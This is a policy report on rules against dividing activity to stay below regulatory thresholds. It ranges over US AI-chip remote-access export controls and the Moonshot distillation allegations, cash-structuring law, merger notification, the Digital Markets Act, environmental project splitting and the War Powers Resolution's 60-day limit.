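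Until recently it was uncertain whether the same rule applied to rented chips. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau had also advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them, and chip imports to Malaysia, Thailand and their neighbours rose sharply.

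The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Access through an intermediary also counts. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers, and an operator that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

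"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for these chips, that many would take just over a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A company would therefore need far more chips than the limit to train a frontier model in a normal time.

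The rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system, which makes it harder to divide a large cluster on paper. But it counts by data centre or linked group, not by customer, so if one Chinese company rented 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators, the rule would not obviously add them up.

To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, an exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before it proceeds. An AI statute could similarly require a developer that won't identify its owners or clients to provide more evidence that it is below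 a threshold.

The Bureau now says that the 2023 rule already covered rented computing. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". WilmerHale also doubts the Bureau's authority over such services, because the Bureau had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently thinking it needed a new statute.

### Singapore subsidiaries and the Moonshot AI case

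A Chinese company that wants the abilities of an American model can buy access to it instead of renting chips and training its own. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, discussed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. That list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and export law did not extend it to subsidiaries that buy AI services, so the report alone did not show a breach.

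The American companies have set their own limits. Google said it allows services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, and in June it suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong. It accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with its Claude models. If that is accurate, each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges, which could look like ordinary heavy use to anyone checking the accounts separately.

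The accusations against Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, involve both chips and models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States could sanction foreign companies that steal American technology.

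MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026), a Thai news report, says the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation entirely baseless, a reply from the government rather than from Moonshot. The report also cites analysts who doubted that distillation alone could explain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, since Fable had been public for only a short time. But it also says Anthropic had detected more than 3.4 million uses of its systems from fake accounts linked to senior Moonshot staff. This evidence comes from a competitor with an interest in the outcome, and none of these statements describes a finding by a court or regulator.

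Even if all the allegations are true, they raise different legal questions. Whoever supplied GB300 servers to Moonshot without a licence probably broke the existing chip rules, because Moonshot has its headquarters in China. It is less clear whether using servers in Thailand broke them. In July the Bureau's published advice still suggested that the rules didn't cover renting computing, and four months later the Bureau claimed that the 2023 rule already did. Distillation involves no shipment of chips, so a case about it would depend more on Anthropic's terms of use and on intellectual property law.

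The November rule would now apply to an arrangement like the alleged one in Thailand if it exceeded the computing limit. The supplier or the data centre operator would need the licence, even though the rule attributes the use to the Chinese parent. The United States can deny chips to an operator that doesn't comply, which gives it some leverage over a customer it can't easily reach. The rule is less likely to affect the Singapore subsidiaries, because they were buying the use of finished models, whereas WilmerHale describes remote access as typically renting capacity in another company's data centre.

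### Ownership rules and pending bills in December 2026

The Bureau also restricts exports to companies it names on its Entity List. A list of names is easy to apply but doesn't identify subsidiaries with different names. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

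The Bureau's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend such restrictions automatically to foreign companies that are at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. It counts direct and indirect holdings and adds different owners' shares together, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). If two listed companies held 30 and 25 per cent of a third company, the rule would cover that company too. A 50 per cent test is easier to apply than a test of control, but it would miss the cloud company with a 40 per cent share and a veto.

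The Affiliates Rule is not in force because the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027, and the rule will return after that unless the Bureau acts again. Exporters still have a duty to look into their customers' ownership, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm links the suspension to China's agreement to pause its own restrictions on rare earth exports, so the date of the rule's return may depend more on trade talks than on how well the rule works.

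Reinstating the rule would not settle the Singapore question. The rule counts owners on the Entity List, a military end-user list and certain sanctions lists, but not the Pentagon's 1260H list. The Atlantic Council recommends expanding the rule and requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose their true owners.

The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but is not yet law. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). If it became law, the Bureau would have a firmer legal basis for the November rule.

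Other chip bills are closer to enactment. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Those people expected the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

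As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. According to Lau and colleagues, an updated version would put the most advanced chips off limits to China for good, whether by purchase or by remote access. That would be stricter than the November rule, under which the Bureau can still grant licences case by case.

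## Commercial rules against dividing work to stay below a limit

American law on cash reporting now contains an aggregation rule, an attribution rule and an anti-avoidance clause. Merger control, platform regulation and environmental law use the same three tools to differing degrees.

### Adding up a day's cash

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the Treasury to require banks and anyone else who took part in a large cash transaction to report it. The Treasury required only banks to report, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). This later caused trouble because a customer who hid the size of a transaction from the bank violated no reporting duty of his own.

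Under the current rule, published on the *Aggregation* page of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all its domestic branches count together. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day does not trigger a report. Cash that arrives at night or over a weekend counts on the next business day. If a customer leaves $4,000 in the night safe on Friday night and another $4,000 on Saturday, then pays in $3,000 on Monday, the bank must report $11,000 for Monday.

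The words "on behalf of" cover deposits made through helpers. If a shop owner sends three employees to three branches with $4,000 each, the bank must report $12,000, provided it knows whose money it is. The word "by" covers one person making deposits for several others. If a messenger deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated shops, the bank must report the $12,000 total, even though neither shop has done anything unusual.

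Limits are harder to apply to companies with a common owner. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) once considered the owner of three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and bank account, who regularly used money from one to pay the others' expenses. FinCEN required the bank to add the businesses' cash together because the owner was running them as one. Under an affiliate rule like California's, common ownership alone would have been enough. FinCEN's approach depends more on how the businesses operate, which is fairer to companies that share only an owner but requires the bank to know much more about them.

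These rules depend on what the bank knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn large sums by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank argued that the law had not given it fair warning that these counted as a single withdrawal. The court upheld its conviction and held that a bank knows whatever its employees collectively know, so it could not avoid liability by having each teller know only some of the facts. But a bank cannot know about deposits at other banks, just as a cloud company cannot see the parts of a training run that a developer has placed with other cloud companies.

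The bank has to add up the customer's deposits and file the form, but nobody has to prove why the customer made several. An honest customer whose deposits trigger the rule loses only some privacy.

The regulations current to 13 August 2026 still set the threshold at $10,000. Consumer prices have nearly quadrupled since 1980, when the same figure applied, so the rule now covers much smaller sums in real terms. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The committee's chairman complained that a Treasury report on updating the thresholds was five years overdue.

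The Treasury has lowered the threshold in a few places. Under an order in effect from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, money services businesses such as cheque cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). Such orders last up to 180 days and let the Treasury respond to evasion in one area without changing the rule for every bank. FinCEN has renewed this one repeatedly since early 2025.

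### Anzalone and the crime of structuring

The aggregation rule covers one bank and one business day, so a customer can avoid it by using several banks or spreading transactions over several days. In 1980 a man named Anzalone bought cheques from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Boston to pay for bonds on behalf of a public official's wife and mother. On 13 November he bought three cheques for $8,500 each, two from different tellers at one branch and one at another. Between 18 November and 1 December he bought nine more, totalling $75,000, on separate dates. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank.

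In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Anzalone's conviction. It found nothing in the Act or the regulations that required a customer to tell the bank about a divided transaction. Punishing him anyway would have denied him the fair warning that the Constitution requires. The court also had evidence that the government's own Comptroller General had told Congress in 1981 that the regulation did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction to get round it. If the government wanted customers to report such transactions, the court wrote, "let it require so in plain language".

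A concurring judge distinguished concealing an existing duty to report from avoiding one that would otherwise arise. The purchases on 13 November totalled $25,500, so the bank already had a duty to report, and a jury might have found that Anzalone was trying to hide the facts that created it. The nine later cheques, bought on separate dates, had created no such duty.

The majority rejected even the charge about 13 November, because the instruction to add up a day's transactions appeared at the time on the Treasury's reporting form but not in the published regulations. The majority held that the form was not binding.

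Other courts were divided on customers' liability. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice lists decisions from the Second, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits that favoured the government, and others from the Seventh, Eighth and Ninth that agreed with *Anzalone*. The same deposits could therefore be a crime in New York but lawful in Boston.

Congress settled the matter in October 1986 by making it a separate offence to structure a transaction, or to help someone else do so, to evade the bank's report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the examination manual that American bank regulators share, defines structuring broadly. A person can structure alone or with others, with any amount of cash, at one or more banks and on one or more days. The total at any one bank on any one day need not exceed $10,000.

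This closed the gap in the aggregation rule without changing the rule. FinCEN gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to prevent a report. The bank does not add these deposits together, because they fall on different business days, but the customer has still committed the offence. Banks must also report suspected crimes, and structuring is among those they report most often, so a bank may report someone for a suspected crime because they divided a deposit to avoid a routine form.

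### What the defendant must know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a casino in Reno, Nevada, with $100,000 in cash towards a $160,000 gambling debt. Casino staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. They lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He learned that the banks had to file reports too, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each at one bank after another. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one each, but cancelled when staff said this would require a report. He returned to the casino with cheques worth $76,000.

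Ratzlaf admitted that he had divided the money to avoid the reports. He argued that he had not known this was illegal, and that the law punished only people who violated it "willfully". The trial judge had told the jury that such knowledge did not matter. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the 1986 offence already required an intent to evade the report, so "willfully" had to add a further requirement. It also reasoned that courts had read the word elsewhere in the same statute to require an intent to disobey the law.

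The majority also doubted that everyone who structures transactions has a bad purpose. It imagined a small business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week because she thinks reports might lead to a tax audit. Other people might fear that word of a large deposit would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law allows similar behaviour elsewhere. In 1873, for example, the Court found nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a stamp tax on cheques of $20 or more.

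The dissenters replied that a person convicted of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions and has set out to deprive it of information. They considered that purpose culpable enough without proof that the person also knew structuring was a crime. They predicted that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority thought that juries could infer that knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

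The dissenters were closer to the truth, at least in the short term. Investigators had usually not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the structuring law, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. The decision also applied to past convictions, and defendants filed large numbers of petitions. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994, eight months after the judgment.

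Prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and acted to evade the report. They no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten if the offence accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

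The owner who fears an audit is therefore guilty today. The government's lawyer had conceded before the Supreme Court that the government's reading of the law would cover her unless she had a special exemption, and Congress then adopted that reading. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a case in which a jury convicted a defendant based on two transactions on a single day, although prosecutors did not claim that the money came from crime.

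The need to prove purpose protects honest customers. Bank regulators warn in their manual against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. In its manual for tax examiners, *Structuring* (2025), the IRS tells them to eliminate legitimate explanations first. A shop may make several small deposits a day only because its insurance covers a limited amount of cash on the premises. These deposits could look like structuring on a bank statement, although the bank would still have to report any daily total above $10,000.

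Congress has also made some evasion easier to prove. Since 1988 a bank selling a cashier's cheque for $3,000 or more in cash has had to verify the buyer's identity and keep a record. Ratzlaf's $9,500 cheques would now leave a record at each bank even though none would trigger a report. Drafters can use a lower, less burdensome threshold of this kind to preserve evidence about activity just below the main one.

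### Merger notification and Canon's purchase from Toshiba

Merger law applies these tools to parties with lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of a large purchase and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The Act does not require the agencies' consent, and if they want to stop the deal, they have to go to court.

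The basic threshold has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026. Between that amount and $535.5 million, notification is necessary only if the companies themselves are also large enough. Above $535.5 million, it is necessary whatever their size. The agencies adjust these amounts every year in line with the national economy, so Congress does not have to debate them as it is now debating the $10,000 cash rule.

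Several of the rules cover divided purchases, whatever the reason for the division. A buyer must count all the voting shares it will hold after a purchase, including those it already owns. If it bought $80 million of a competitor's shares in March and wants another $80 million in September, the second purchase brings its total to $160 million (if the share price hasn't changed), and it must notify. For assets such as factories or patents, it must generally add up what it has bought from the same seller within 180 days. An attribution rule combines the holdings of every company under the same ultimate parent. A parent controls a company if it holds at least half of the votes or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the board.

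The buyer has to do this calculation, and it knows its own subsidiaries much better than a bank knows who sent a depositor. The rules can apply to an investor who adds a modest holding to an existing one and has no plan to influence the company, although the Act exempts some purely passive investments. An investor who has to file pays a fee and faces some delay.

The anti-avoidance clause, section 801.90 of the regulations, disregards any transaction or device used for the purpose of avoiding notification and applies the Act to the substance of what the parties did. Unlike the structuring offence, it doesn't need a separate penalty, because once the device is disregarded, the companies have failed to notify. That can cost them more than $50,000 for each day of the violation. The government has to prove the purpose, but only to the lower standard of proof that applies in civil cases.

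In March 2016 Canon, the Japanese camera maker, agreed to buy Toshiba's medical equipment business for about $6.1 billion. Toshiba was recovering from an accounting scandal and wanted the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, but competition authorities in several countries would need months to review the sale. The companies therefore used a new company called MS Holding as an interim buyer. It bought all the voting shares, which made up 95 per cent of the share capital, for about $900. Canon paid the $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options to buy the rest. It exercised the options in December 2016, after the authorities had cleared the deal.

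Canon's March purchase included almost nothing that counted toward the American threshold, which is measured in voting shares. But Canon had paid the full price and bore the commercial risk, while the legal owner had put in only a nominal sum. In June 2019 the Justice Department alleged that the arrangement was a device for avoiding notification. Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each, so no court decided how section 801.90 applied.

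The European Commission reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It treated the two steps as one merger because the first was necessary for Canon to gain control, and it did not have to show that Canon was trying to avoid the rules. EU law allows fines for negligent as well as deliberate breaches. In the same month as the American settlement, the Commission fined Canon €28 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for carrying out part of the merger before clearance. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in May 2022.

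The Commission had cleared the merger without conditions in 2016, but it fined Canon for acting before the review was complete. Acting early matters in an authorisation system because an authority that learns of a deal afterwards may be unable to undo it. The American payments came to only about 0.08 per cent of the price and the European fine to about 0.5 per cent. A seller that needed $6 billion by the end of the month would have found penalties of that size tolerable.

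The European approach is easier to enforce but puts more innocent deals at risk. Banks sometimes hold a company for a few months while the final buyer arranges its finances, and companies can have a good tax or accounting reason to carry out a deal in two linked steps. In the United States, such a reason would count as evidence that the deal was not meant to avoid the rules, while in the EU it would mainly affect the size of the fine.

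### Two studies of deals below the threshold

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Thomas Wollmann studied the effects of the United States raising its main merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001. Companies no longer had to report mergers worth between those two figures, but still had to report larger ones. Wollmann compared the two groups before and after the change, and separated mergers between companies in the same industry from other mergers. A general market slump would have affected both size groups, so a change seen only in the newly exempt mergers probably came from the new threshold.

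Investigations of deals newly exempt from reporting fell almost to zero, although the agencies could still investigate them because American competition law applies to mergers of every size. Mergers between competitors became more common among the newly exempt deals, relative to the larger ones. Companies had probably held back from buying small rivals before the exemption because officials would have looked at the purchase.

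This is strong evidence that notification matters, even where an authority can formally act without it. The European Commission's power to designate an AI model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has the same weakness. But Wollmann's study measures the effect of leaving deals unexamined, and does not show that companies disguised or divided their deals. A company that bought a $30 million competitor in 2002 may never have thought about the threshold, and if it had, it could rely on an exemption that Congress had deliberately created.

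The better evidence of avoidance comes from *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023), which compares the number of deals on either side of the notification threshold with the smooth distribution expected if companies ignored it. There were about 40 per cent more deals just under the threshold than expected. A general liking for round numbers can't easily explain the cluster, because the threshold changes every year, usually to a figure that isn't round, such as $133.9 million.

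The deals below the threshold also tended to have contract terms that left more room to negotiate or assign a low value. When part of the payment depends on future events, for example, the buyer's board may have to estimate the fair value itself. After these acquisitions, the share prices, profit margins and product prices of the buyers and their competitors rose, as one would expect if the deals had weakened competition.

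Researchers can use this method to show that avoidance happens, but not to identify the companies responsible. Suppose a smooth distribution predicts 100 deals just below the threshold and researchers find 140. The excess of 40 is 29 per cent of those deals, so an official who treated all 140 as avoidance would be wrong about most of them. Some of the 40 may also have been lawful. A buyer who bargains a price down to $133 million and pays only that has made a smaller purchase. That deal would appear at the same place in the data as one in which the buyer agrees on $150 million but moves $17 million into a sham consulting contract, a device that section 801.90 disregards.

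### Splitting platforms and building projects

The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", which are large digital platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It must meet the user figures three years in a row and offer the service in at least three member states.

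A company could easily divide its user numbers, for example by turning a marketplace with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids a company to split a service by contractual, commercial, technical or other means in order to escape the thresholds. It also allows the Commission to designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split. The second provision is more useful because it removes the benefit of splitting without the need to punish anyone.

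The words "in order to" make purpose part of the prohibition. The Commission must establish that purpose, though Article 13 lets it demand the necessary information from the company. Under the Act's ordinary rules, by contrast, a company above the thresholds must report this and bears the burden of showing that it is not a gatekeeper. Cases will probably be harder when a company separates two functions for engineering reasons or because users prefer a simpler app. Internal messages about why it made the change would then be important evidence.

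Environmental law has dealt with divided projects regardless of why they were divided. A 1985 European directive required governments to have the environmental effects of certain projects assessed before approving them. Each country could set its own thresholds for many types of project, and Ireland set them mainly by area. Peat extraction, for example, needed an assessment only if it covered 50 hectares or more.

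In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these thresholds broke the directive because they were based only on area, and a small project in a sensitive place can do serious damage. Ireland had also failed to ensure that nobody could defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects. For example, five neighbouring peat works of 40 hectares each would drain 200 hectares of bog, but none would need an assessment if each were considered separately.

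The ruling was against the Irish government. The Commission had to prove that Ireland's law allowed cumulative effects to escape assessment, but it did not have to show that any developer had divided a project on purpose. This makes sense because a bog suffers the same damage whether one company planned all five works or five companies arrived independently. Assessing cumulative effects can be unfair to the last applicant, who may have to pay for a study of damage mostly caused by earlier neighbours. Lawmakers can also be at fault if they choose a threshold that developers can too easily avoid by dividing projects.

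### How the tools compare

| Rule | Tool | Must anyone prove intent? | Who bears the burden? | Innocent conduct it may catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cash total | Aggregation and attribution | No | The bank adds up what it knows | A messenger with deposits for two unrelated shops |
| Cash structuring offence | Anti-avoidance | Yes, a purpose of evading the report | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | An honest owner who fears an audit or a burglary |
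| US merger holdings and parents | Aggregation and attribution | No | The buyer calculates and notifies | An investor adding a little to an old holding |
| US merger rule 801.90 | Anti-avoidance | Yes, a purpose of avoiding notification | The government, in a civil case | A two-step deal with a tax or timing reason |
| EU treatment of linked merger steps | Aggregation | No, though a fine requires at least negligence | The Commission | A bank holding a company briefly for the final buyer |
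| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Anti-avoidance | Yes, for the prohibition | The Commission, which can demand information | A service divided for engineering reasons |
| Irish environmental ruling | Aggregation | No | The Commission against the state; then national authorities, project by project | A small project among unrelated neighbours |

Rules that ignore intent mostly have mild consequences, such as a bank filing a form, a buyer waiting 30 days, or a developer paying for a study. When the consequence is prison, American law requires proof of purpose. Congress and the Supreme Court disagreed in 1994 about whether purpose was enough, and Congress's position prevailed. The EU's fine on Canon is the main exception in the table, because it was large in absolute terms and the Commission did not need to prove a plan to avoid review.

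An aggregation rule is easy to apply because it needs only figures and a period over which to add them. But the period becomes a new threshold that people can plan around, whether it is one business day for cash or 180 days for assets. Lengthening it means adding together more unrelated transactions. An anti-avoidance clause has no fixed period, so it suits conduct that stretches over months or several institutions, but whoever enforces it has to investigate motives.

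Attribution rules depend on information about relationships, and they work best when the duty falls on whoever has that information. A company knows who its parent is, but a bank may not know that the person at the counter works for its largest customer. The cash rules therefore also subject the customer and the helper directly to penalties.

Congress at first imposed only a reporting duty, and *Anzalone* shows that a court may be unwilling to add much to a criminal statute to fill a gap lawmakers have left. If an AI statute counts each model separately and has no anti-avoidance clause, a developer who divides a training programme into two smaller models could make much the same argument as Anzalone did about his nine later cheques.

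Lawmakers could judge whether they need such a clause by counting cases just below a threshold, as Kepler, Naiker and Stewart did. The method requires many cases and reliable figures for those below the threshold. Commercial databases list thousands of small mergers, with prices for many of them. Far fewer AI models have been trained with close to 10^25 operations, and developers often do not publish the figure. For some years, therefore, a cluster just below the threshold would be hard to distinguish from chance.

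## When a legislature must approve force or be told of arms sales

Banks, merging companies and platforms all answer to an authority that can check their figures. Limits on military force, by contrast, restrict the government itself, and the official who would have to stop at the threshold usually decides whether the country has reached it. The US War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, during the Vietnam War, has the longest record of arguments about such a limit.

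The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have long ordered military action on their own authority. The War Powers Resolution accepts this for a limited time. The limit is measured in days and applies separately to each set of hostilities, but the Resolution has no rule for deciding when one set ends and another begins.

### How the 60-day limit works

A president who sends forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. A 60-day period starts when the president submits the report or when it is due, whichever comes first, so a president cannot gain time by failing to report. The president must withdraw the forces at the end of that period unless Congress has declared war, passed a specific authorisation or extended the period by law.

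The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. David Janovsky of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* that this is not "a 30-day blank check".

The 48-hour deadline is a reporting trigger, and the 60-day limit is an authorisation trigger. Unlike companies merging in the EU, a president can use force first and needs Congress's consent only to continue beyond 60 days.

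The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, so the deadline was 1 May, 62 days after the first strikes. Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains that the limit is 62 days because it includes the time allowed for the report.

The Resolution also requires reports when forces equipped for combat enter another country or substantially enlarge a force already there. These reports don't start the clock. Presidents often write only that they are reporting "consistent with" the Resolution, and sometimes argue later that the report was not the kind that starts the clock. Lawfare notes that Trump used this wording in March but appeared to give up the argument on 1 May, when his letter to Congress acknowledged that hostilities had begun in February.

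In 1999, President Clinton continued bombing in Kosovo past the War Powers Resolution's deadline, arguing that Congress had authorised the campaign by approving money for it. This was hard to argue because, under section 8, a spending law does not count as authorisation unless it specifically states that it does.

### What INS v. Chadha changed

Congress originally gave itself the power to order the president to withdraw from an operation before the 60 days were up. To do so, both chambers had to pass a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature.

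In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed one chamber of Congress to cancel an official's decision to let a foreigner stay in the country. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Most lawyers have since assumed that concurrent resolutions under the War Powers Resolution are not binding either. Congress responded by creating a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

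If every member votes, a simple majority is 218 representatives and 51 senators, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls this an inversion of the Constitution, because the president should need a majority in Congress to go to war, but Congress now needs a supermajority to stop the president.

Congress has never used the War Powers Resolution to end a military campaign. In 2019 both chambers passed a joint resolution against American involvement in the war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed it and Congress lacked the votes to override the veto. In June 2026 both chambers passed a concurrent resolution directing him to withdraw from hostilities with Iran, but he ignored it, as Murray reported in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*.

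The concurrent resolution is arguably binding despite *Chadha*. In that immigration case, Congress was taking back a power it had given to an official, whereas the power to declare war was never the president's. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the Democrats' efforts on Iran, made a similar point when he told reporters that the president "can't veto the Constitution". But the White House disputed the June resolution's validity, and administrations of both parties have taken the same view, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

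The 60-day limit therefore matters more than its drafters probably expected. It is the only part of the Resolution that requires withdrawal without another vote, and it applies only during "hostilities".

### Two definitions of hostilities, and Libya in 2011

Congress did not define "hostilities" in the statute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its 1973 report that it replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new term was somewhat broader. The committee took the term to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

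In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition of hostilities, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing forces. If American warships surrounded a port and turned back every tanker, and nobody fired, the committee would probably have counted this as hostilities, but the State Department would not have.

Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane argue in Just Security that the committee's view should carry more weight because it came from the legislature that passed the law, not the executive that tried to veto it. They concede that Congress would have a much stronger case if it had put the definition in the statute. A committee report can help interpret a law but is not itself law.

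The most detailed case for a narrow reading came from the Obama administration. American aircraft began bombing Libya in March 2011 to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. NATO soon took command, and American strikes continued past the 60th day in May. In June Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities, for four reasons:

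- The mission was limited, and American forces played a supporting role in a NATO operation that implemented a UN resolution.
- American forces were exposed to little danger, since there were no ground troops and Libya could not effectively threaten the aircraft.
- The risk of escalation was low, again because there were no ground troops.
- The means were limited, mostly to strikes on air defences and some drone strikes.

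Koh relied on the factors in combination and did not claim that any one was enough. He could also point out that Congress had passed the Resolution in response to a war that killed tens of thousands of American soldiers. He did not challenge the Resolution's constitutionality.

The administration had reported the same campaign as hostilities in March. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles legal questions within the executive branch, disagreed with Koh, as did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee approved a bill stating that the Libyan operations were hostilities, including support such as intelligence and refuelling that involved no shooting, but the bill never became law.

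Koh's factors also replace a limit in days with a judgement that has no fixed quantities. He didn't specify how many strikes would be too many, or whether three factors would be enough without the fourth. Two of the four depend on keeping American troops out of danger, so the argument gets stronger as long-range weapons improve, regardless of the harm to the people being bombed.

### The strikes on boats

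The Trump administration took this argument further in November 2025. Since 2 September, American forces had been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration accused of carrying drugs. At the 60-day mark, an anonymous senior official told the Washington Post that the Resolution applied only to operations that put American service members in danger. The official said that drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes and that the boats' crews could not reach the Americans.

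This test is simpler than Koh's. He had treated low risk to American forces as one of several considerations, in a mission with allies and a UN mandate. The official treated low risk as enough by itself, and the boat strikes did not have allies or a UN mandate.

Bridgeman and Finucane reply that the administration had already reported the first strike to Congress under the Resolution. Because no troops had entered another country, only a report of hostilities fitted. The same kind of attack on the same kind of target can't easily have stopped counting as hostilities two months later.

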